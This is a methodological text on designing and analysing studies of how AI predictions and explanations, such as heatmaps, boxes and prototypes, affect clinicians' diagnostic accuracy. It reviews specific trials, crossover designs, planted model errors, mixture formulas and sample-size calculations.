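The explanation in a "with explanation" condition can range from one sentence to a full screen. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak gave 28 clinicians varying amounts of explanation in a breast-cancer task and found that more did not always improve trust or diagnosis. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the explanations started with the AI's confidence score, then moved to a map of the tumour's location, and then to a more detailed map with confidence added. As the detail increased, clinicians became less accurate than with the simplest version of the AI and found the explanations harder to understand. Their trust did not change significantly.

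Each level added a different kind of information, so the clinicians may have had too much to take in, or one element, such as the map, may have misled them. A team would need to test the elements individually and together to separate these possibilities. Length alone is a poor guide to how much advice helps. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, the list of five diagnoses was the longest advice, averaging 209 words, and helped least, but the step-by-step reasoning was nearly as long, averaging 189 words, and helped more.

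A useful extra arm in a heatmap study gives radiologists a plain box around the region that the heatmap marks most strongly. If they do as well with the box as with the heatmap, the heatmap helped them only by showing where to look.

The timing of an explanation can matter as much as its content. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested timing and transparency together with eight professionals who score overnight sleep recordings. They marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep visible in the brain's electrical activity. The AI's help was either opaque or transparent, and scorers received it either from the start or after they had finished, as a quality check. Every scorer worked under all four combinations. This factorial design can reveal whether transparency matters more at one moment than at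 the other.

When scorers received the help as a quality check, the transparent version improved the median accuracy of their markings by about 30% over the opaque version. But transparency and late timing both slowed the work, and most scorers preferred to have help from the start.

The 30% gain is hard to interpret. The transparent version showed the model's confidence and decision threshold as well as the signals that influenced it, and the confidence display might account for much of the gain. Kraft and colleagues also measured accuracy mainly against the annotation standard they had used to train the model. Scorers who copied the model more closely would tend to do better by that standard, whether or not other experts would agree with the extra markings. The researchers built a second reference from the scorers' consensus, but used it only as a secondary check.

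Spitzer and colleagues cite research that found the opposite: diagnostic suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a first hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. The best timing may depend on the task, since reviewing a long series of small markings is different from making one diagnosis. Unless the study is testing timing, the explanation should appear at the same moment as the prediction does in the prediction-only arm. A clinician who records a diagnosis, sees the prediction, and only then opens the explanation has had an extra chance to reconsider.

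### Which clinicians see which condition

In a between-clinician design, researchers randomly assign each clinician to one condition. Spitzer and colleagues used this design, as did Senoner and colleagues in their two-arm comparison of radiologists with and without heatmaps. No clinician needs to see a case twice, and nothing a clinician learns in one condition can affect their performance in another. But the groups contain different people, and Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that with 23 to 30 radiologists in each, one group may be more skilled by chance. Dropouts can make the groups differ further. Of the 156 radiologists who agreed to take part in the Spitzer study, 42 did not finish. If long explanations drive impatient people away, the patient ones who remain will make those explanations look better.

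In a crossover design, each clinician works in every condition, in random order, and so serves as their own comparison. Ud Din and colleagues describe a 16-participant crossover study by Natali, Famiglini and colleagues (2023), in which orthopaedists were no more accurate when colour-coded heatmaps accompanied the AI's predictions.

A fixed sequence takes everyone through the conditions in the same order, usually from unaided to prediction-only to explanation. The neurosurgery and insulin studies did this, as did the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues. Clinicians can't unsee a prediction, so the unaided reading of any one case has to come first. But practice also improves performance. In *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Significantly Improves Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies by Pathologists* (2020), 14 pathologists graded prostate biopsies and later graded them again with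 AI. Five expected to have done better the second time, of whom three credited their greater experience with the image viewer and two credited the AI.

Suppose practice adds 2 points per session and the explanation adds nothing. If everyone sees the prediction alone in the second session and with the explanation in the third, the explanation will appear to add 2 points. If half the clinicians see these two conditions in the opposite order, practice helps both equally and the difference disappears.

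Participants tend to do better in the last condition because they have had more practice. If the explanation always comes last, a lack of improvement is therefore more convincing than an improvement. The neurosurgeons had already practised twice before they saw the heatmaps, and they still gained only 0.8 points. Fatigue could have the opposite effect, but probably a smaller one if the sessions are on different days.

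Clinicians may also remember the cases. The usual precaution is a washout period, a gap long enough for them to forget. He and colleagues left at least a week, and they accept that the fixed order may still have had a minor effect. A week seems short for a striking case. It is safer not to repeat cases at all, which is possible if the team divides them into sets. With 60 X-rays and three groups of clinicians, the plan could look like this:

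| Clinicians | Session 1: X-rays 1–20 | Session 2: X-rays 21–40 | Session 3: X-rays 41–60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | Unaided | Prediction-only | Explanation |
| Group 2 | Prediction-only | Explanation | Unaided |
| Group 3 | Explanation | Unaided | Prediction-only |

Every clinician reads each X-ray once, and every X-ray appears in all three conditions. In this plan, though, unless clinicians start with the explanation, they always see it right after the prediction-only condition. A team with enough clinicians would add three more groups to cover the remaining orders of the conditions.

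Clinicians will remember what they have learned about the model, however long the washout period. A radiologist who learns from heatmaps that the model relies on the "portable" label will distrust its predictions on portable films in the next session, with or without a heatmap. This carryover improves performance in the prediction-only arm and makes the explanation look less useful than it is. If the purpose of an explanation is to teach clinicians when the model fails, a between-clinician design is better.

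A team that can run only two arms should choose prediction-only and explanation. Each additional arm allows another comparison but needs more clinicians or more of their time. The AI's accuracy on its own takes no clinician time to measure and is always worth reporting. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who were shown its reasoning.

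| Arm | What the clinician sees | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided | The case | Does the whole package improve on current practice? |
| Prediction-only | The case and the prediction | How much does the prediction help by itself? |
| Explanation | The same, with the explanation | What does the explanation add to the prediction? |
| Placebo explanation | The same prediction, with an uninformative explanation | Does the content matter, or only the presence of an explanation? |
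| Location box | The same prediction, with a box around the region | Does a heatmap do more than show where to look? |
| Shorter or longer explanation | The same prediction, with less or more detail | How much detail helps? |
| Delayed help | The same prediction and explanation, after a first decision | When should the help appear? |
| AI alone | No clinician takes part | Do clinicians with the AI do better than the AI by itself? |

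## Choosing cases and including the AI's mistakes

A study needs to include some cases that the AI gets wrong. If every prediction is right, clinicians who copy the AI without looking at the patient will score 100%, and the explanation that most encourages copying will look best.

### Building the case set

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) describes its case set in enough detail for another team to copy the method. The researchers studied how hospital clinicians treat acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem often caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), sometimes in combination. They began with 121 consecutive patients from one hospital, so they could not just pick textbook examples. From these they chose 45 who resembled the whole group in difficulty,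 with each disease about as common as in national reports.

The reference standard is the answer that counts as correct. In this study, at least four physicians independently read each patient's record and scored each disease from 1 (likely) to 4 (unlikely). The researchers averaged the scores and used 2.5 as the cutoff. If the scores for pneumonia are 1, 2, 3 and 3, the average is 2.25 and the patient counts as having pneumonia. A clinician who disagrees is marked wrong, even though two of the four experts also scored pneumonia as closer to unlikely. A team can repeat its analysis without such cases to see whether they affect the result. It should also hide the AI's predictions from the experts, who might otherwise be influenced by them and make the AI look more accurate than it is.

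None of the cases should come from the model's training data, because models tend to do unusually well on patients they were trained on. Public images are risky because the training data may include them. The X-ray model that Jabbour and colleagues used was trained on two public collections, so images from either would have been a poor test of it.

Clinicians also need the information they would have at work. Participants in this study saw each patient's history, medication, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Fifteen other physicians tested the cases, and the team revised them until the physicians agreed each case contained enough information for a diagnosis. If a study shows only the X-ray, the AI will probably seem more useful than it is, because clinicians can't check its prediction against a normal temperature or a raised white-cell count.

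A representative sample may still contain too few of the patients who matter most. The FDA guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers software that marks possible abnormalities on scans. It requires enough test cases to estimate performance in each important group, such as patients with other diseases or images taken in different ways. For the pneumonia model, one such group would be patients whose films carry the "portable" label.

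### Adding more patients with the disease

Enrichment means giving a disease a larger share of a study's cases than it has in practice. Studies of rare diseases almost always need it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. At that rate, a radiologist would have to read the mammograms of at least 12,500 women to see 50 cancers.

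But people search differently when they expect to find something. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern in a hospital. Over nine months they added 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of a breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together and missed a much smaller share of the cancers than radiologists had in ordinary work.

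Some of this distortion cancels out when a team compares two arms with the same cases. But an enriched study may still underestimate the benefit of a heatmap that draws attention to rare cancers, because the heatmap helps less when radiologists already expect cancer in half the cases.

Enrichment also changes how often a positive prediction is right. Suppose a model detects 90% of pneumonias and correctly clears 90% of patients without it. If half the patients in the study have pneumonia, 90% of the model's positive predictions are right. If only 5% have it, as might be the case on a ward, the model raises 45 true alarms and 95 false ones per 1,000 patients, so only 32% are right. Clinicians in the enriched study could learn to believe the alarms, which would lead them to accept too many false ones on the ward. Reweighting the results afterwards adjusts for how common the disease is, but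 it can't change how clinicians behaved during the study. The team should enrich no more than it has to, avoid telling clinicians how common the disease is in the study, and publish the proportions it used.

### A study in which the AI was always right

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 US clinicians to diagnose strep throat from a photograph and a list of symptoms. Each clinician judged four patients using the Centor score, a standard checklist that estimates the chance of strep, and then four more using a mock-up AI's verdict of "positive" or "negative". The verdict came with one of three kinds of support: the AI's accuracy statistics, the contribution of features such as redness and pus, or similar past cases.

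The clinicians recognised 10% of the strep cases with the Centor score and 60% to 62% with the mock-up AI, whichever kind of support they saw. But the mock-up was always right, so the results would look the same whether the clinicians weighed the explanations carefully or simply copied its answer. The study therefore could not have detected over-reliance. Gomez and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that agreeing with wrong advice has different implications. They used only correct advice to keep the study short.

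The comparison has other problems. The study had no prediction-only arm, and participants saw the Centor score and the AI with different patients, who may have differed in difficulty. Even for patients who had strep, the Centor display gave a likelihood of only 11% to 17%, so it was reasonable to read it as "negative". The gain from 10% to about 60% may largely be due to showing the word "positive" instead of a low percentage.

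Few studies analyse correct and incorrect AI advice separately. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals, and found that only 13 did this. In three studies, explanations tended to make clinicians do worse when the AI was wrong.

### Deliberately biased models

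In a trial published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and other researchers at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and randomly assigned 226 to see predictions with heatmaps and 231 to see predictions alone. The clinicians read nine vignettes of patients with respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were each a cause. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, the first two vignettes came without AI, the next six with it, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

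Three of the six AI-assisted vignettes used a standard model and three used a biased one. The trial's registration, which the website Syfrah reproduces, lists three biases, and each clinician saw only one of them. Depending on the bias, the model always gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, or of COPD when the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Its predictions for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model. The heatmaps were real Grad-CAM output and appeared whenever a score was above 50 out of 100.

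Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3 to 77.8).

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

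With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who saw predictions alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Clinicians with heatmaps were still clearly less accurate than without AI, so the heatmaps did not undo all of the harm. The trial can't show whether they undid none of it or more than half.

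According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a model presented as detecting pneumonia in older patients had learned to predict age instead. On one patient's X-ray, its heatmap marked features outside the lungs, such as bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the research team had thought the heatmaps were obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model.

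They may not have done so partly because a misplaced heatmap helps only if a clinician notices that the colour lies outside the lungs, concludes that the model is using the wrong evidence, and then discounts a confident score and returns to their own judgement. Jabbour gives a similar reason, that clinicians have to understand both the AI's explanation and what it communicates. The participants were also hospital clinicians, not specialists in reading X-rays or in AI, and each encountered the biased model only three times. Grad-CAM's coarse maps are often somewhat off target even when the model is right, so some clinicians may have taken a strange one for ordinary imprecision.

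The trial can't show which of these reasons mattered most. A follow-up could add an arm that gives clinicians a plain sentence such as "this prediction relied mainly on areas outside the lungs". If that restored accuracy, the problem would be reading the heatmap; otherwise, it would be that clinicians don't know how to respond to a prediction based on the wrong evidence.

The researchers planted biases that could only make the model overdiagnose. As expected, the harm came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases their patients didn't have. A model that missed pneumonia might do different harm, and clinicians would have had no explanation to inspect because low scores came without a heatmap.

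### Marked regions against prototype images

In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and partner hospitals ran a chest X-ray experiment that examined two kinds of explanation separately for correct and incorrect AI advice. The participants were 220 US physicians, three-quarters of them residents, including 132 radiologists and 88 specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight X-rays with advice from "ChestAId", a fictional assistant that the researchers described as comparable to experts. The advice was correct for six randomly chosen X-rays and incorrect for the other two.

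The researchers also randomly assigned each physician to one of two explanation formats. One used boxes to mark the regions that supposedly informed the advice. The other showed a prototype image, a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, beside the patient's film. Three radiologists, not a model, created both kinds of explanation to resemble the output of a good AI system.

When the AI's advice was right, physicians shown boxes were correct 92.8% of the time and those shown prototype images 85.3%. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.39). Boxes therefore helped physicians benefit from good advice more than prototype images did, but the experiment had too few cases with wrong advice to show whether boxes also made bad advice more dangerous. The experiment also had no prediction-only arm,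 so it can't show whether either format was better than no explanation.

ChestAId also displayed a randomly chosen confidence level between 65% and 94%. When its advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes than with prototype images only if the confidence was low, while the other physicians did so only if it was high. These results are difficult to interpret because the researchers drew tighter boxes and chose more typical prototypes for high-confidence advice, so the quality of the explanation changed along with the confidence level.

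The researchers also proposed a measure of what they called simple trust, or "reliance without verification". It is how far a physician's final diagnosis moved towards or away from the advice, divided by the seconds spent considering it. Quick agreement gives a large positive score, quick rejection a large negative one, and slow decisions a score near zero. Boxes produced higher scores than prototype images, even when the advice was wrong.

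That is a warning sign, but the measure partly reflects reading speed. A physician who fully adopts the advice after 20 seconds scores 5 percentage points per second. If looking at a box takes five seconds less than looking at a second X-ray, the same physician scores 6.7 with the same trust in the advice. Physicians did spend about four seconds less on advice with boxes.

The results also varied greatly with the mistake. On a film showing pneumonia in the right upper lung, ChestAId's wrong suggestion was congested blood vessels, and physicians still got the diagnosis right in 24 of 45 readings. On a film with a broken rib, the wrong suggestion was a lung nodule, and they were right in only 8 of 58. The broken rib was hard to see even with correct advice. A study with only one or two kinds of mistake could make the same explanation look safe or dangerous, depending on which mistakes the team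 chose.

### How the mixture decides the winner

Overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the share of cases with right advice, then:

overall accuracy = *p* × (accuracy with right advice) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy with wrong advice)

In the Johns Hopkins experiment, *p* was 0.75, which gives 0.75 × 92.8 + 0.25 × 23.6 = 75.5% for boxes and 0.75 × 85.3 + 0.25 × 26.1 = 70.5% for prototype images. A different *p* would have given different results.

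| Share of cases with right advice | Boxes | Prototype images | Advantage of boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 92.8% | 85.3% | 7.5 points |
| 90% | 85.9% | 79.4% | 6.5 points |
| 75% | 75.5% | 70.5% | 5.0 points |
| 50% | 58.2% | 55.7% | 2.5 points |
| 25% | 40.9% | 40.9% | 0 points |

The two formats perform equally well when the advice is right only 25% of the time, and no hospital would use such a model. On these figures, boxes are the better choice for any plausible AI. But the 25% figure depends on the 2.5-point difference with wrong advice, which is very uncertain. If we treat the readings as independent, the data are compatible with boxes being anywhere from about 11 points worse to 6 points better when the advice is wrong. If boxes were 11 points worse, the advice would have to be right about 59% of the time for the two formats to perform equally well.

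The formula also counts every error equally, although missing a collapsed lung is far worse than reporting a nodule that isn't there. And it assumes that clinicians would respond to each piece of advice in the same way however often the AI is wrong. Physicians who see a mistake in one case in four may become warier than those who see one in fifty, so a team can't be sure that a result at 75% accuracy would hold at 98%.

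### An average that hid the harm

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five scenarios without AI and 12 with a simulated AI recommendation, which was right in eight and wrong in four. Five experts had rated the drugs for each patient. A clinician's choice scored 1 if the experts mostly considered the drug among the best, 0.5 if they mostly considered it fair and 0 if they mostly considered it poor.

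Clinicians scored significantly worse with wrong AI recommendations (0.299) than without AI (0.357). They scored 0.384 with right recommendations, which was not significantly better than working without AI. The harm from wrong recommendations didn't show in the overall average with AI, which was 0.356, because that figure combined both kinds of recommendation.

The recommendations came with no explanation, a placebo explanation (a statement that they were based on the patient's diagnosis codes), a list of four influential features, or relevant prescribing rules.

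| Explanation | Score with right recommendation | Score with wrong recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Influential features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

In the experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians scored lowest when a wrong recommendation came with a list of features, significantly below their score without AI. That difference combines the effects of the recommendation and the explanation. Compared with the same wrong recommendation and no explanation, the feature list lowered the score by only 0.036, and the two confidence intervals overlap widely. The experiment is good evidence that wrong recommendations do harm and that explanations fail to prevent it, but only weak evidence that the feature list made the harm worse.

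The low scores may also partly reflect the reference standard. Several antidepressants are often reasonable for the same patient, and all five experts worked in the northeastern United States, so some of the "errors" may have been differences in training. This is less of a concern when the task is to identify a broken rib.

### Natural or planted mistakes, real or simulated explanations

| Study | Source of the wrong advice | AI-assisted cases affected | Explanations |
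| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gomez and colleagues | None | None | Mock-ups |
| Michigan trial, 2023 | Models built to be biased | Half used a biased model | Real heatmaps |
| Johns Hopkins experiment | Radiologists | A quarter | Drawn or chosen by radiologists |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Drugs that experts rated poorly | A third | Simulated |
| Jabbour and colleagues | The model's own mistakes | Half contained at least one | None |

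Planting mistakes lets a team choose the number and kind of mistakes in the study. It is also the only practical way to test a specific fault, such as reliance on the "portable" label, before it harms anyone. But planted mistakes may fall on easy cases, where clinicians would notice them at once, while a model's own mistakes often fall on cases that clinicians also find hard.

A model's mistakes can make clinicians' decisions worse. In their 2025 study of 259 clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues selected 28 of the model's 135 predictions, and about nine in ten of those 28 were wrong. For these, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the predictions. In a third condition, clinicians didn't see the 28 predictions and were told that the model was deferring to them. Their accuracy was 55%, and they left 42% of the diseases that needed treatment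 untreated, compared with 31% without AI. The experiment used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, which no hospital could do. Even so, clinicians behaved differently when the AI deferred than when they had no AI, so a team can't use results from the unaided arm to predict what clinicians will do when the AI withholds a prediction.

Simulated explanations are useful for comparing formats because researchers don't have to build a model first. Twelve of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed used simulated AI. But a radiologist who draws a box to support a wrong diagnosis will probably draw a convincing one, whereas a real heatmap for a wrong prediction might look odd. If clinicians can learn to recognize the AI's mistakes from that oddness, a study with simulated explanations won't measure the benefit. To support a claim about a particular method, such as Grad-CAM,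 a study has to use that method's real output.

Corrupting the explanation is different from making the prediction wrong. He and colleagues shuffled the factors given to explain an insulin dose but left the dose unchanged. Their experiment therefore tested whether bad explanations undermine a recommendation, but not whether good explanations help reveal that a recommendation is wrong.

For a study meant to inform a hospital's decision, the best default is to use the model's own mistakes with its real explanations, plus a few planted mistakes for known shortcuts. Suppose the pneumonia model is wrong on 60 of 600 X-rays it has never seen, and the study uses three sets of 20 X-rays. At the natural error rate, each set would include only two mistakes. The team could instead draw 18 of the 60 mistakes at random and put six in each set, with a balance of false alarms and missed pneumonias. Whoever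 draws them should not have seen the heatmaps, because choosing mistakes with strange-looking heatmaps would make the explanations seem better at exposing errors than they are. Whether six per set is enough also depends on the number of clinicians.

The team then reports clinicians' accuracy separately for cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, and uses the mixture formula to estimate accuracy in practice. If clinicians with heatmaps are correct on 95% of the films the model got right and 50% of those it got wrong, their raw average in the study is 81.5%. Their estimated accuracy at the model's natural error rate of 10% is 90.5%.

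## How many clinicians and cases, and how to analyse them

Having too few cases or too few clinicians to read them limits what a study can show, and a large number of clinicians cannot make up for having only a handful of cases.

### Whom to recruit

A study should recruit the kind of clinicians its claim is about. The FDA recommends readers who represent the intended users, so a heatmap meant for emergency doctors on night shifts should be tested with emergency doctors, including junior ones if they work those shifts.

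*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in doing so. Everyone diagnosed eight X-rays with written advice that was always correct. On four of them, chosen at random, arrows drawn by a radiologist also marked the area that supposedly led to the diagnosis.

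The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't show that the groups differ, so these results don't establish that only the non-radiologists benefit. The gains differ by only 2.3 points, and the published p-values imply a p-value of about 0.5 for that difference. Gaube and colleagues did not include a term for it in their statistical model. They point out that the radiologists were already so accurate that they had little room to improve.

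Other studies disagree on whether experts or non-experts benefit more. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, AI support of any kind helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, non-experts more in six and experts more in two. A team should therefore recruit clinicians across the full range of experience among its intended users.

It should also recruit from several hospitals, because colleagues in one department share habits. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare, software that predicts risks from patients' records and explains them with charts and text. Clinicians at a regional hospital rated its usability 72 out of 100, while those in two departments of a leading national hospital rated it 56 and 55. The groups had only eight, five and three members, so the gap may be due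 to chance. But a study at only one of these hospitals would have produced a score that might not apply to the other.

Training should resemble what a hospital would provide. Zhu and colleagues gave a ten-minute tutorial with a practice case and warned that the AI could be wrong. Clinicians in both arms need the same instruction on the task and the AI, and those in the explanation arm also need to learn what the colours or scores mean.

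Pay affects both recruitment and effort. Gaube and colleagues offered entry to a raffle and fell short of their target of 256 physicians. A flat fee attracts more people but rewards those who rush, while a bonus for accuracy may make clinicians more careful than they are at work. A flat fee is probably better, provided the team records reading times to see who rushed.

### Why readings are not independent

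If 20 clinicians each read 60 X-rays, their 1,200 readings provide much less evidence than 1,200 independent readings would. A skilled clinician tends to be right on many X-rays, and a faint shadow is hard for everyone to spot. Researchers who treat every reading as independent will usually get a confidence interval that is too narrow.

When each clinician works in only one arm, the standard formula for the effective number of readings is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of readings per clinician and ρ is the correlation between two readings by the same person. If 20 clinicians each read 60 X-rays and ρ is 0.1, their 1,200 readings are equivalent to about 174 independent ones (1,200 / 6.9). The formula doesn't allow for the clinicians having read the same X-rays.

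The usual solution is a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, whose analysis accounts for variation among both clinicians and cases. The FDA notes that the fully crossed version, in which every clinician reads every case under every condition, has the greatest statistical power for a given number of cases. It recommends at least four weeks between two readings of the same case.

For a yes-or-no outcome such as a correct diagnosis, researchers can use a mixed model. For clinician *i* and case *j*, it might be:

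> log-odds of a correct decision = β₀ + β₁E + cᵢ + dᵢE + kⱼ + hⱼE

E is 1 in the explanation arm and 0 in the prediction-only arm.

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| β₀ | Log-odds of a correct decision with the prediction alone, for an average clinician and case |
| β₁ | Average effect of adding the explanation |
| cᵢ | How skilled clinician *i* is |
| dᵢ | How much more or less than average the explanation helps clinician *i* |
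| kⱼ | How easy case *j* is |
| hⱼ | How much more or less than average the explanation helps on case *j* |

The last four terms are random effects, which means the model treats these clinicians and cases as samples from larger populations. In lme4, a package for the statistics program R, the formula is `correct ~ E + (1 + E | clinician) + (1 + E | case)`. A crossover study also needs a term for the session. A study with separate groups has to drop dᵢ, because no clinician works in both arms. To estimate the effect separately for right and wrong predictions, the team adds a variable for whether the AI was wrong and its interaction with E.

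Gaube and colleagues used a simpler model of this kind, with terms for the physician and the X-ray but none for variation in the arrows' effect. The variance was 0.60 between physicians and 1.10 between X-rays. The odds of a correct diagnosis were therefore about eight times as high on an X-ray one standard deviation easier than average as on one that was one standard deviation harder. The same comparison between physicians gives a factor of about five.

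Those estimates come from only six of the eight X-rays, because one showed nothing to mark and another was missing its arrows because of a technical fault. The arrows also seemed to help much more on the hardest X-ray than on the others, and hⱼ would capture this kind of variation.

The model's main result, that arrows multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.30, applies only to advice the researchers had labelled as a radiologist's. For advice labelled as coming from an AI, the same model gives a factor of about 1.3, so 2.30 is the wrong figure to quote for AI advice. The difference between the two factors was not statistically significant, so the data don't show that the label mattered.

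### Trading clinicians against cases

Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, show how the two numbers trade off. They used data from an earlier study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI display. The outcome was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a radiologist rates a random patient with a tear as more suspicious than a random patient without one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between the displays, a similar study would need these numbers:

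| Radiologists | Patients | Readings per radiologist | Total readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | More than 2,000 | More than 4,000 | More than 12,000 |
| 5 | 213 | 426 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 340 | 2,040 |
| 8 | 134 | 268 | 2,144 |

With five or more radiologists, the total number of readings hardly changes, so recruiting more people mainly reduces how many readings each one does. Splitting the radiologists into separate groups, one for each display, is less efficient. It takes 20 radiologists, ten per group, and 2,700 readings of 135 patients to get about the same power as eight radiologists who use both displays.

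The numbers needed also depend on how far the conclusion should extend. With five radiologists, 126 patients are enough if the result only has to hold for those five radiologists (fixed readers), and 166 if it only has to hold for those patients (fixed cases). Hillis and Schartz complain that researchers often don't say which they mean. The recent reader study *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* explicitly treats both readers and cases as random, which a hospital with other doctors and patients needs.

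Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for a result that extends to other readers. Jackson and colleagues excluded 222 papers from their review for having fewer than 30 clinicians, partly to limit their workload and partly because smaller studies are unlikely to generalise to other clinicians. For studies of explanations, 30 is the safer minimum, because people react to explanations so differently. In the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues, explanations made one clinician agree with the model far more often and another far less often.

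### 113 radiologists and seven lesions

Senoner and colleagues recruited radiologists in the United States through a company that paid them regardless of their performance. Of the 122 who started, four did not finish, two ran out of time and three gave the same answer for every image. The remaining 113 had worked as radiologists for 13.5 years on average.

Each participant judged whether 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. One group saw the AI's score, and the other saw the same score with a heatmap. Both groups knew that the AI could make mistakes but not how often.

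| Outcome | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Time per X-ray | 10.7 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of films with lesions and the share of films without lesions that a radiologist reads correctly. It rose by 4.7 percentage points with heatmaps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3, p = 0.010). Both groups detected the same share of lesions, so the whole gain came from films without lesions. We calculate that radiologists cleared about 77% of these films with heatmaps and 68% without, so each radiologist using heatmaps raised roughly four fewer false alarms.

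The finding that clinicians overruled fewer wrong predictions is based on only about five films. Senoner and colleagues report no statistical test of it, and the one-sided tests they used elsewhere can detect a benefit but not a harm.

Only seven of the 50 films showed lesions, so reading one more of them correctly raises a radiologist's balanced accuracy by 7.1 points, more than the whole effect of the heatmaps. Reading one more of the other 43 correctly raises it by only 1.2 points. Having both groups read the same films reduces this problem. A very faint lesion lowers both groups' scores, so its effect largely cancels when researchers subtract one score from the other.

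Differences between films in how much the heatmap helps do not cancel out. Senoner and colleagues calculated one score per radiologist and compared the two groups' averages, with no term for the film. Their confidence interval therefore shows how much the result might change with other radiologists reading the same 50 films, but not with other films.

The published figures aren't enough to calculate how much this matters, but an assumed value gives a rough idea. Suppose the heatmap's effect varies between films with a standard deviation of 10 points. With seven films of one kind and 43 of the other, this variation would contribute a standard error of about 2.0 points, which combined with the existing 1.8 gives 2.7. The 95% interval would then run from about −0.6 to 10.0 and include zero, as it would for any standard deviation above about 8 points.

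Using 25 films with lesions and 25 without would reduce that extra uncertainty from 2.0 to 1.4 points for the same amount of reading, whereas adding radiologists would not reduce it. However, having lesions on half the films would make the task less like ordinary practice.

### Working out the number of clinicians

A sample-size calculation needs the smallest effect worth detecting (*d*) and the spread of scores between clinicians (*s*, a standard deviation). It also needs the power, which is the chance of a statistically significant result if the effect really is that large. For 80% power and a two-sided 5% test with separate groups, the usual approximation is:

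> clinicians per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

The study by Senoner and colleagues provides a realistic estimate of the spread in radiologists' scores. Its standard error of 1.80, with about 56 radiologists per arm, implies a standard deviation of about 9.6 points. For an effect of 4.7 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 92 / 22, or about 65 radiologists per arm.

If the same clinicians work in both arms, their differences in skill mostly cancel. The study then needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − *r*)s² / d² clinicians in total, where *r* is the correlation between clinicians' scores in the two arms.

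| True gain from the explanation | Separate groups, clinicians per arm | Same clinicians in both arms, total (*r* = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.7 points | 65 | 33 |
| 3 points | 160 | 80 |
| 1.5 points | 640 | 320 |

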